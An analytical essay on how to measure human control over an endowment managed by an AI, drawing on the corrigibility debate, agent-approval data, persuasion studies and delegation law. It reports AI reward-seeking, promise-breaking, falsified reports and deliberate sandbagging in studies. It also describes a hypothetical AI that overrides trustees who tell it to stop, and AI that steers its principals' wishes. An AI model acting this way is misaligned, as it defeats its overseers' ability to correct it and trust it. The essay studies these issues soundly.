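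Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has separate arguments for known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and unknown misalignment that is pervasive. The AI that misuses only large grants would be misaligned in some contexts, while the disloyal copies would be pervasively misaligned. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice very unlikely. It claims that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low, but the report lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

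The trustees could try to keep the stakes low permanently by requiring a human signature on any grant above $100,000. That would protect the large grants, but only by taking those decisions back from the AI, which moves the money from D to H in the two tallies. They could also give 100 agents $10 million each, so that no agent ever has access to the full $1 billion. This works unless the agents can act together, in which case they have the same opportunity as a single agent with the whole endowment.

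### Stated wishes and wishes on reflection

To measure alignment, one has to know which wishes to compare the spending with, and people's wishes can conflict with their own aims. Wei Dai raised this as an objection to the strategy-stealing argument. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, such as neglecting the long term or failing to understand a complicated strategy that would serve them well. An AI that respects these mistakes will gain less influence than one that works out its user's ultimate aims and pursues them with all its skill. The gap grows if unaligned AI systems exploit the mistakes.

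Suppose the trustees distrust markets and insist on keeping the foundation's $1 billion in a deposit that earns 1% a year, while an unaligned AI earns 5% a year on another $1 billion. After 30 years the foundation has $1.35 billion and the unaligned AI has $4.32 billion. The foundation's share of the two funds has fallen from 50% to 24%, even though its AI followed every instruction.

Christiano answered that Wei Dai had misunderstood the kind of wish he meant, which was closer to "make me money, and make sure that I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company". He distinguished preferences as elicited, which are what people say when asked, from preferences on reflection, which are roughly what they would say after thinking it through under good conditions. On his account, an aligned AI serves preferences on reflection, so the foundation's AI might be right to override the trustees'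 preference for deposits if, on reflection, they want to have as much as possible to give away.

He argued that we have to interpret even the wish to stay in control this way, because people cannot always tell whether they are in control. A trustee who signs whatever a charming swindler puts in front of her feels in control until the money is gone. An AI that protected only her feeling of control would let the swindler continue.

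Christiano thought an idealised process of reflection was the best method anyone could hope to find for discovering people's actual preferences. He did not define those preferences as the result of reflection, and he thought the process could fail. For instance, a person might become more selfish as he reflected and end up opposed to the values he started with.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced corrigibility so that people could always switch an AI off. Wei Dai warned that an AI that serves its user's reflective preferences will resist being switched off if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano replied that people's reflective preferences include a preference for corrigible AI, so serving those preferences should rarely conflict with corrigibility. He added that if a well-calibrated AI with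 a good understanding of people did decide not to defer, we should expect it to be right on average.

That may be true, but the trustees could not easily rely on it. They would have to know that their AI was well calibrated, and they would learn of its decision not to defer only when their instructions stopped working. Christiano also accepted that an aligned AI may not defer to its user. He described an AI that is given an indirect definition of its user's long-term values and pursues them effectively. It would probably disempower the user in the short term, to expand faster and keep the user safer, and he would call it aligned but not corrigible.

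Suppose the trustees want to fund schools, and the AI predicts that after ten years of study and debate they would prefer to prevent pandemics. It moves the whole billion to pandemic prevention today. The trustees tell it to stop, but it carries on. Humans control all of the money if the trustees' reflective wishes count and the AI has predicted them correctly, but none of it if their stated wishes count.

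The case for 0% seems stronger at first. The AI would not redirect the money if the trustees asked for something else, so they fail the counterfactual test for their current wishes. They might pass it for their reflective wishes, but nobody can check, because the ten years of debate haven't happened. The AI is acting on its own forecast, and D's AI could defend its private project the same way. There may also be no single conclusion to forecast. The trustees might favour pandemic prevention after ten years of seminars with epidemiologists, and schools after ten years of visits to villages. If the AI decides which kind of reflection counts, it has a large influence on the answer.

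But some unstated wishes should count. If a trustee types one zero too many and approves $50 million for a village library, an AI that queries the figure and pays $5 million is doing what she wants, because she would see the mistake as soon as the AI pointed it out. Christiano drew a similar line when describing one kind of limited AI system, which would not pursue short-term goals wildly different from its user's but might correct errors that the user could recognise as errors.

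A reasonable rule is to count spending on unstated wishes as human-controlled if the principals accept it after the AI explains it. If they don't accept it, or the AI never explains it, a range is more honest than a single figure. For example, if the AI spends $700 million as the trustees ask and $300 million as it thinks they would one day ask, the human share is between 70% and 100%, and auditing the grants won't narrow that range.

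### What is known about present models

Research on current AI models does not provide the value of a that the formula requires, but it gives some idea of how the models fall short.

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

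They started with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. For each fictional world, they generated about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, in which some authority prefers one style. They then trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If both copies write code in the style their grader prefers, the model prioritizes the grader's preferences over users'.

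In the early experiments, a model that learned only what one authority wanted tended to assume that the others wanted the same. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please users, so the documents had to describe two authorities who wanted conflicting things.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or the developer's leadership. It usually identified the authority each model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of coding tasks, probably because the original model already leaned that way.

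They then tested four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. The run was for capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, the results changed much less over the run.

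In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they had taught it the reverse. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's supposed preference therefore made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

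This is limited evidence about AI agents in use, because the snapshots had no safety training and came from one run of an older model, and nearly all the tasks involved code. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise was smaller and less certain. But Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, such as later snapshots remembering the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results. They also collect signs of similar behaviour in newer models. In one case Anthropic reported, a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

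The experiment in effect applies the counterfactual test to real models. Suppose the trustees score their AI every quarter on how many children it reports as vaccinated. An AI that had learned to please its grader would behave like A's AI as long as good scores required real vaccinations. If false reports began to score better, the AI would start directing the money toward raising its score rather than toward what any human wants. If the scoring stopped, it would have no particular reason to keep serving the trustees.

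Alignment is also difficult to measure, since a model that tries to please its grader will try to do well on alignment tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. AI companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests.

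Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) in response to the institute's test and three other incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems. It names two problems in Anthropic's own models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second problem doesn't fit neatly into either tally. If the foundation's AI broke into a health ministry's database to find the districts with the most malaria, it would be serving the trustees' stated aim rather than its own, but it would also be violating a wish so obvious that none of them had thought to state it.

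*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the August report. METR then reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

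METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. But it thought that Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Anthropic had also left examples out of the public version that made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

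Jurkovic and colleagues also attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and to a lesser extent to safeguards or alignment training. If so, a low risk of catastrophe is weak evidence for a high value of a. When a disloyal AI is too weak to get away with much, the trustees are in roughly the same position as D's attentive board, because they can still notice and take the money back. They might not be able to if the AI had the same motives but were more capable.

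## Who decides when the AI knows more than its principal

Trustees often lack the information they need to notice that an AI has gone wrong. Suppose the board in version A has to approve every grant. The AI has compared 4,000 clinics, and the trustees have visited three. When the AI proposes a clinic that none of them has heard of, they can refuse, but they have no better clinic to suggest, so they approve the grant. The AI has in effect chosen the clinic, even though the trustees still have all their rights.

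*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Its examples are all human. Shareholders have limited control over a company's directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often rubber-stamp what divisions propose.

### Why an uninformed principal says yes

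In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent have to choose one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates them. Each party would do badly out of at least one of the projects, so neither wants to pick blindly. The principal puts effort into investigating, and with probability E she learns what every project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The agent learns what the projects are worth with probability e. If the principal has formal authority, there are three possible outcomes:

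- With probability E, the principal is informed and picks her favourite project, whatever the agent proposes.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent is informed. It proposes its own favourite, and the principal accepts because she would probably do worse by choosing for herself. The agent then has real authority.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither is informed and no project goes ahead.

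What the principal loses by accepting depends on how well the agent's aims match hers. If her favourite project is worth B to her, the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average. The congruence parameter α (alpha) is greater than 0 and at most 1. In the simplest case, only two projects are worth considering, one worth B to her and the other worth nothing, and α is the probability that the agent prefers the same one. Her expected payoff, after subtracting the cost g(E) of informing herself, is

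EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Suppose the trustees know enough to judge 5% of grants (E = 0.05) and the AI knows enough to judge 90% (e = 0.9). The board then decides 5% of cases and the AI decides 85.5%. In the other 9.5%, neither knows enough to make a grant. The board's payoff before costs is 0.905B if the AI's aims match the board's completely (α = 1), and 0.734B if α is 0.8.

The board could also give up its formal authority, so that the AI decides whenever it is informed. The payoff would then be eαB + (1 − e)EB − g(E). Subtracting this from the first formula shows that, for given values of E and e, the right to overrule the AI is worth

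Ee(1 − α)B

The right matters only when both parties are informed and want different things. If the best use of a year's grants is worth $50 million to the board, the right is worth $450,000 a year when α is 0.8 and nothing when α is 1.

With a fully congruent AI, then, the board gets the same payoff whether or not it can overrule the AI. The decision tally credits the AI with 94% of the grants that go ahead, while the wishes tally credits the board with all of them. The model doesn't settle which tally is right, but it does show that an AI can come to make nearly all the decisions without any disloyalty or change in the trustees' rights. The equal payoffs are a weak reason to say the board is still in control, because B measures only how much the board values the result.

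People seem to care about authorising an action as well as about its outcome. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send emails and change files. Students regretted actions the agent took without showing them first, even when they rated the result a success. They most wanted prior approval for an email to a professor (4.65 on a scale of 1 to 5), and their trust was also lowest for that task. Checking which file to hand in for a grade had higher stakes but didn't provoke the same reaction, perhaps because they could verify the answer. The sample is tiny, and none of the students had used a comparable agent before.

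Aghion and Tirole also work out how much effort the principal should put into informing herself. The benefit of a small increase in E is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With e = 0.9, this is 0.28B if α is 0.8 and 0.1B if α is 1. If α is 1 and the AI is always informed, the benefit is zero, and the trustees gain nothing by reading the reports. A more loyal and knowledgeable AI therefore gives its board a good reason to look less closely. But the board has to act on the α it believes in, and if it wrongly believes that α is 1, it will stop checking the AI when it still needs to.

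Even a little checking helps, though. Suppose α is really 0.8 and the board still investigates 5% of grants. It will then discover that the AI has proposed something the board doesn't want in 0.9% of all grants. The board has about a 60% chance of making at least one such discovery in 100 grants, and is almost certain to make one in 1,000. This assumes that the AI can't predict which grants the board will investigate, since otherwise it could behave well on those and do as it liked with the rest.

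An uninformed board can also use its veto to get information. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify at no cost, from soft information, which the other party must take on trust. If one of the likely projects would be harmful, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent supplies hard information that rules that project out. For example, the trustees may be unable to judge whether a clinic is the best choice, but they can insist on proof that it exists and treats patients.

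### How people use their authority over AI agents

The most detailed data on approvals come from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. In early 2026, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

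Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between messages from the user), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were actively monitoring the agent, letting it run and stepping in when something went wrong. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement among humans, which they call contingent delegation. The agent needs no prior approval, but the principal can stop a project later at some cost, so she does so only when the project is bad enough to justify it.

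But interruptions are an imperfect measure of overruling. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up early.

The agent can also hand decisions back to the user. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Offering a choice returns some authority to the user, but the agent still chooses when to ask and which approaches to offer.

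Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer, users were approving 97% of requests for permission. That rate could come from principals who approve without checking, or from principals who investigate every request from a very loyal agent. Telling these apart requires evidence of what people do when they ought to refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with such a command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. So people may fail to refuse even when they have the right to and the evidence is on their screen. The testers had little of their own to lose in the practice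 environment, and they might have been more careful with their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product.

An automated check now approves or blocks each action by default. It stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it let through. Users keep formal authority because they can still switch back to manual approval, but real authority over individual actions now lies mostly with two AI systems, one that proposes actions and one that checks them. If the foundation's board adopted a similar check, it would probably catch more bad grants but make even fewer of the decisions itself.

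Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds a similar division in about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

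The decision tally therefore depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose running the foundation for a month takes 10 planning decisions, such as choosing between malaria and schools, and 90 execution decisions, such as choosing between two suppliers of bed nets. At the programmers' rates, the trustees would make 7 of the planning decisions and 18 of the execution decisions, or 25% of the total. But most people would say that the choice between malaria and schools matters more than any choice of supplier, and if planning decisions are given enough weight, the trustees' share rises above half.

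In the same data, each instruction from a user whom Anthropic's classifier rated an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about 5 for a novice. This complicates the idea that an agent gains authority because its principal is ignorant. But the amount of work an agent does is a poor guide to its authority, since 12 actions that follow a precise instruction may leave it less to decide than 5 that follow a vague one. Another limitation is that Claude classified the users and decisions from transcripts alone.

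How much people rely on an AI depends on how accurate they believe it is, and those beliefs can be slow to change. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated AI with a fixed accuracy in each of three tasks: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. Across 7,200 trials, participants chose whether to accept the AI's output or act on their own. They revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have according to probability theory. Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next 3 to 4 points more confident, even though its accuracy differed between tasks. Trustees who have seen their AI write flawless minutes may therefore place too much trust in its work on epidemiology.

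### Options the board never sees

Aghion and Tirole assume that an informed principal knows every project. But in practice, boards usually choose from a shortlist, and if the AI draws up the shortlist, it has some authority even over trustees who read every page.

The shortlist may also reflect the values of the company that built the AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) is named after the range of recommendations that a model can realistically produce once its vendor has trained it to be safe, honest and harmless. An organisation can reword its instructions, but it can't move the model outside this range without access to the model itself.

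Park measures how far a model's recommendations can move from their default by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a model recommends option B with probability p under neutral wording, where p is at least ½, the wording has to shift it by at least

½ ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))]

before it recommends the other option as often as B. This comes to 0.51 for p = 0.9 and 1.61 for p = 0.99. The stronger the default, the harder it is to reverse.

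Park tested this on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep producing while it monitors the levels or halt production to find the source. Park put each dilemma to the models in neutral terms, then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, with 50 answers for each version. Park counted a reversal when a model that had mostly favoured the cautious or ethical option mostly favoured the other one under pressure.

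| Model | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The totals differ because Park counted only dilemmas in which the model had initially favoured the cautious option. The drop in the two Llama rows is large because the untrained model chose that option only 58% of the time on average, so a slight push was enough. All four models are small and, by late 2026, old. Many boards would be pleased to have an adviser that still prioritises food safety when someone raises shareholders' interests.

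Another experiment is more worrying for a board because the task had no obviously right answer. Park had the Llama models rank five groups with a stake in a decision, such as how to cut costs. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. A foundation that used such a model might find local communities or its own staff ranked higher or lower than the trustees would rank them, even though nobody on the board had chosen the change.

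If the vendor's employees intended these priorities, control has moved from the trustees to the vendor, but the human share of control on the wishes tally is unchanged because humans still supplied the priorities. If the priorities are an unintended side effect of training, they don't belong to any human, and the part of the outcome that depends on them is hard to credit to anyone.

### When the AI produces the wish

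An AI can also influence what the trustees want. Under the previous section's rule, spending on unstated wishes counts as human-controlled if the principals accept it after the AI explains it. But they might accept it only because the explanation changed their minds.

Suppose the trustees want to fund schools and the AI's private project is vaccine research. The AI spends a year writing briefing papers that make vaccine research look irresistible. The trustees vote for it unanimously, the AI carries out their decision, and the wishes tally now puts the human share at 100%.

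The counterfactual test can miss the problem too. If the trustees had voted for schools, the AI would have funded schools, so the outcome depends on their wishes on the day of the vote. But the AI had made sure that they would not vote that way. This board might still score its full 2 bits of power on Heitzig and Potham's measure, which does not take into account how the board came to have its goal. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the AI has raised α by changing the principal. They treat α as fixed, although they mention that a principal might raise it by recruiting and training suitable agents.

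One way to repair the test is to vary the wishes that the trustees had before the AI's briefings. If they would have voted for vaccine research whatever they had wanted at the start, the match between their wishes and the outcome doesn't show whether they had control. Which wishes should count depends on what changed them. Version B's trustees changed their minds for reasons of their own, so their new wishes count, and they lost control because the AI kept following the old ones.

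*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had weeks of notice, paid time to prepare and cash bonuses. They moved people's agreement with a British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

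The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The listeners were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

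Covert persuasion over a longer period has had much weaker effects. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people and gave some of them a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) also argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

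This is reassuring about voters, but less so about trustees. Most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but the trustees discuss grants with their AI at every meeting and rely on it for most of what they know. One person can also decide a board's vote. Suppose four of seven trustees favour schools and three favour vaccine research. If each of the four independently had a 21% chance of changing sides, there would be a 61% chance that at least one would switch. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 4%. These figures are only illustrations, since neither experiment involved a board or an adviser its members had known for years.

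Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But if the trustees sign a $50 million grant while they feel persuaded, the money will be gone by the time their enthusiasm wears off.

An AI can even influence what people do without much changing what they understand. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. The AI mostly recommended cutting back. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but hardly changed their uncertainty or their grasp of the economic concepts. In the model's terms, they acted differently without much increase in E.

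### Advice and steering

Human advisers also shape what their principals want, so if influence were enough to remove control, no board would ever have controlled its money. A foundation's programme officers, for example, write the briefing papers and choose which villages the trustees visit. A trustee whom nobody had influenced would have few views about malaria.

The reply is right that influence alone can't be the problem, since it matters how the influence works. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. By this standard, an AI that invents trial results to promote vaccine research is manipulating the board, but it may only be persuading the board if the results are real.

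The trustees can't tell which is happening from how satisfied they are. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made its promotion far less effective, and later corrections could reverse the promotion's effect.

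Even an AI that made only true statements could steer the board towards vaccine research, by describing every success of the vaccine laboratories and leaving out the schools. It would help if the board knew what the AI was trying to achieve. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot under different labels. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 points when it was labelled as AI. When people also saw its instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

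About half the effect therefore depended on people not knowing the chatbot's purpose. The remaining half is closer to the influence one would want from an adviser, though people may discount a good argument when they learn that its source has an agenda. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure is only as reliable as whoever writes it. An AI with a hidden project would be unlikely to disclose it voluntarily.

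A better test is whether the advice would have been different if the evidence, or what the trustees care about, had been different. This applies the tracking condition to the advice instead of the spending. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments, both human and AI, fail this test because each had a position to defend before the conversation began. The board could run the test by giving copies of the AI altered evidence in which schools do far better than vaccine research, then checking whether the recommendation changes. It could also get briefings from a different AI or a human expert, and wait a few months before voting on anything large. Waiting has a drawback, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

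If the AI had settled on vaccine research before it wrote the first briefing paper, the resulting grants should count as AI-controlled, even if the trustees voted for them enthusiastically. The grants should count as human-controlled if the AI would have recommended schools if the evidence had favored them, even though the AI changed the trustees' minds.

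## How law and accounting count delegated control

Courts, regulators and accountants regularly have to decide who controls money that one party owns and another manages, because somebody has to disclose a shareholding, repay a profit or include a fund in its accounts. Their rules assume managers are people or firms, but one can apply them to the foundation by treating its AI as a firm the board has hired. US securities law, US merger control and international accounting standards all give much more weight to the principal's right to take back decisions than to the agent's loyalty.

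### The sixty-day rule

Investors with large stakes in US listed companies have to disclose them. *Determination of beneficial owner* (Rule 13d-3 in the Code of Federal Regulations) defines who counts as holding a stake. The "beneficial owner" of a share is anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell it, directly or through any kind of contract or understanding.

A person with neither power still counts as a beneficial owner if she has the right to acquire one of them within sixty days. That right can come from an option to buy the share or from the ability to revoke a discretionary account, in which a manager trades without asking her. So a client who has never read an account statement but can dismiss her manager at a month's notice beneficially owns every share in the account.

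Because the rule covers anyone who "has or shares" power, two parties can beneficially own the same stock. If the trustees in version A can dismiss their AI within sixty days, they beneficially own its whole portfolio. So does the AI, which votes and trades the shares. This double counting is harmless in a disclosure rule, since regulators want to hear from everyone with power over a large stake. A measure of the human share of control can't count this way, because the trustees' billion and the AI's billion would add up to twice what the foundation has.

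Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, advised in 2009 that a shareholder who has delegated all authority to vote and sell its stock to an adviser does not need to report beneficial ownership if the contract gives it no right to rescind that authority within 60 days. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, quoted this guidance in its 2020 ruling in *Packer v. Raging Capital Management, LLC*.

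On this reading, the trustees in B and C are not beneficial owners of the foundation's shares, because they can never dismiss the AI. This is true in C even though the AI votes every share as they would wish. D's trustees can dismiss their AI at will, so they are beneficial owners, as A's are, despite the AI's private project.

A principal's intentions can change the result. If A's trustees have to give ninety days' notice to revoke, they would normally fall outside the sixty-day rule. But the sixty-day limit does not apply if they acquired the right to revoke in order to influence who controls the company whose shares the AI holds. Under another clause, people who use a trust, proxy or similar device as part of a scheme to evade the reporting requirements count as beneficial owners whatever powers they have given up.

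### Packer v. Raging Capital

A fund that wants to give up beneficial ownership of its securities can agree to give slightly more than sixty days' notice before taking back control of them. In 2012, Raging Capital Master Fund gave an adviser, Raging Capital Management, sole authority to vote and trade all its securities. The fund could end the agreement only at the close of a fiscal quarter, and only with at least sixty-one days' written notice. It would have had to wait between two and five months to get its powers back, depending on when it gave notice.

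The fund then bought more than 10% of a class of shares in the flower seller 1-800-Flowers.com and sold shares within six months of buying. Under section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, a beneficial owner of more than 10% must hand the profit from such trades to the company, whatever the owner intended. Brad Packer, a shareholder, sued on the company's behalf, and in August 2019 a trial court ordered the fund to pay about $4.9 million.

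The fund argued that it had delegated beneficial ownership to its adviser. But registered advisers are exempt from this liability for shares they hold for clients, unless they are trying to influence who controls the company, and Packer did not allege that the adviser was doing so. William Martin, who controlled the adviser, was exempt too. If this argument had succeeded, none of the three defendants would have had to repay anything.

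The Second Circuit found fault with all three of the trial court's reasons for rejecting the delegation. One was that the parties were too "intertwined". The appeal judges thought this word too vague for a law that imposes liability without fault, which courts are supposed to apply narrowly. Another was that the adviser was the fund's agent for all purposes. The appeal judges answered that every client of an adviser makes it an agent, but only for voting and investing.

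The last reason was that Martin had signed the agreement for every party, so he could presumably change it "with a few strokes of a pen" and remove the sixty-one days. The appeal judges replied that authority to sign a contract does not necessarily include authority to amend or end it. Martin was one of the fund's three directors, and he swore that its board could act only by majority vote. Packer argued that the other two did what Martin wanted, while Martin called them independent. One of the two sat on about 200 boards, had never met Martin and attended the quarterly meetings by telephone. The trial court could not resolve this dispute without a fuller record or a trial, so the Second Circuit vacated the judgment and sent the case back.

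Packer's argument implies that the more completely the adviser dominated the fund's board, the more easily the fund could have ended the agreement, and the stronger the case that the fund controlled the shares. That may be sensible when the aim is to stop a fund from escaping liability through a contract its adviser can cancel, but it would be a poor way to measure human control. Suppose the AI in version C had so much influence over the trustees that they signed anything it drafted, including changes to its own mandate. On Packer's argument, the shares would then belong to the foundation because it could revoke the mandate at any time, even though the trustees would have less say over the money than before.

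After the case went back to the trial court, that court dismissed it in March 2023, ruling that Packer had not alleged the concrete injury that a federal lawsuit requires. The Second Circuit reversed the dismissal in June 2024 without deciding who beneficially owned the shares. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines 1-800-Flowers Case Over Investor Standing* (2024). No decision on beneficial ownership appears to have followed, so it is still unclear whether the sixty-one days protected the fund.

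The same appeal court has since accepted that a contract can keep an investor below the 10% threshold. Chapter11Cases' *When Blockers Hold* describes the court's July 2026 ruling on a claim for more than $300 million in profits from trading in the retailer Bed Bath & Beyond. The investor's contract capped its stake, and the cap applied automatically. Judges seem more willing to believe that a party lacks a power when it cannot waive the restriction. C's trustees would be in that position if no document they signed could dismiss the AI.

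### Revocable proxies in merger control

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviews mergers in the United States, and the parties to some deals must notify it in advance. Whether a deal requires notice depends partly on who controls the companies and trusts involved.

An informal interpretation from the FTC (2012) concerns an irrevocable trust that a couple had set up for their adult child, who could appoint and remove at least half of the trustees. The child then gave the father a broad power of attorney, which let him use this right in the child's place. A lawyer asked the FTC's staff to confirm that the child still controlled the trust because the child could revoke the power of attorney, even if the father could replace half the trustees in the meantime.

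The lawyer compared the power of attorney to a revocable proxy, which lets someone vote another person's shares until the owner cancels it. Such proxies are not counted when determining whether their holder controls a company. Similarly, the assets of a revocable trust count as the holdings of the person who set it up. The staff agreed with the lawyer, but their informal views do not bind the Commission.

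This approach is easier to turn into a share of control than Rule 13d-3, because it doesn't count both the father and the child as having control. In versions A and D, the trustees would have all the control and the AI none, however many decisions it made. Versions B and C are harder to classify, because the staff considered only a power that its giver could revoke. The lawyer's only argument for leaving control with the child was that the child could take the power back, which the trustees in B and C cannot do. This suggests that an irrevocable power would shift control to whoever holds it, though that doesn't strictly follow.

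### When an agent's power counts as the principal's

Accountants need a concept of control because a company that controls another has to consolidate it, which means adding the other's assets, debts and income to its own accounts. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes standards that companies in many countries follow. Its standard on this subject, the IASB's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), usually goes by the name IFRS 10. An investor controls a fund under IFRS 10 only if it has all of the following:

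- power over the fund, meaning existing rights that give it the current ability to direct the activities that significantly affect the fund's returns
- exposure, or rights, to returns that vary with the fund's performance
- the ability to use its power to affect its own returns.

Suppose the foundation puts its $1 billion into a separate fund that the AI manages, and all the gains and losses belong to the foundation. The foundation then has variable returns in all four versions, so whether it controls the fund depends on whether it has power over the fund.

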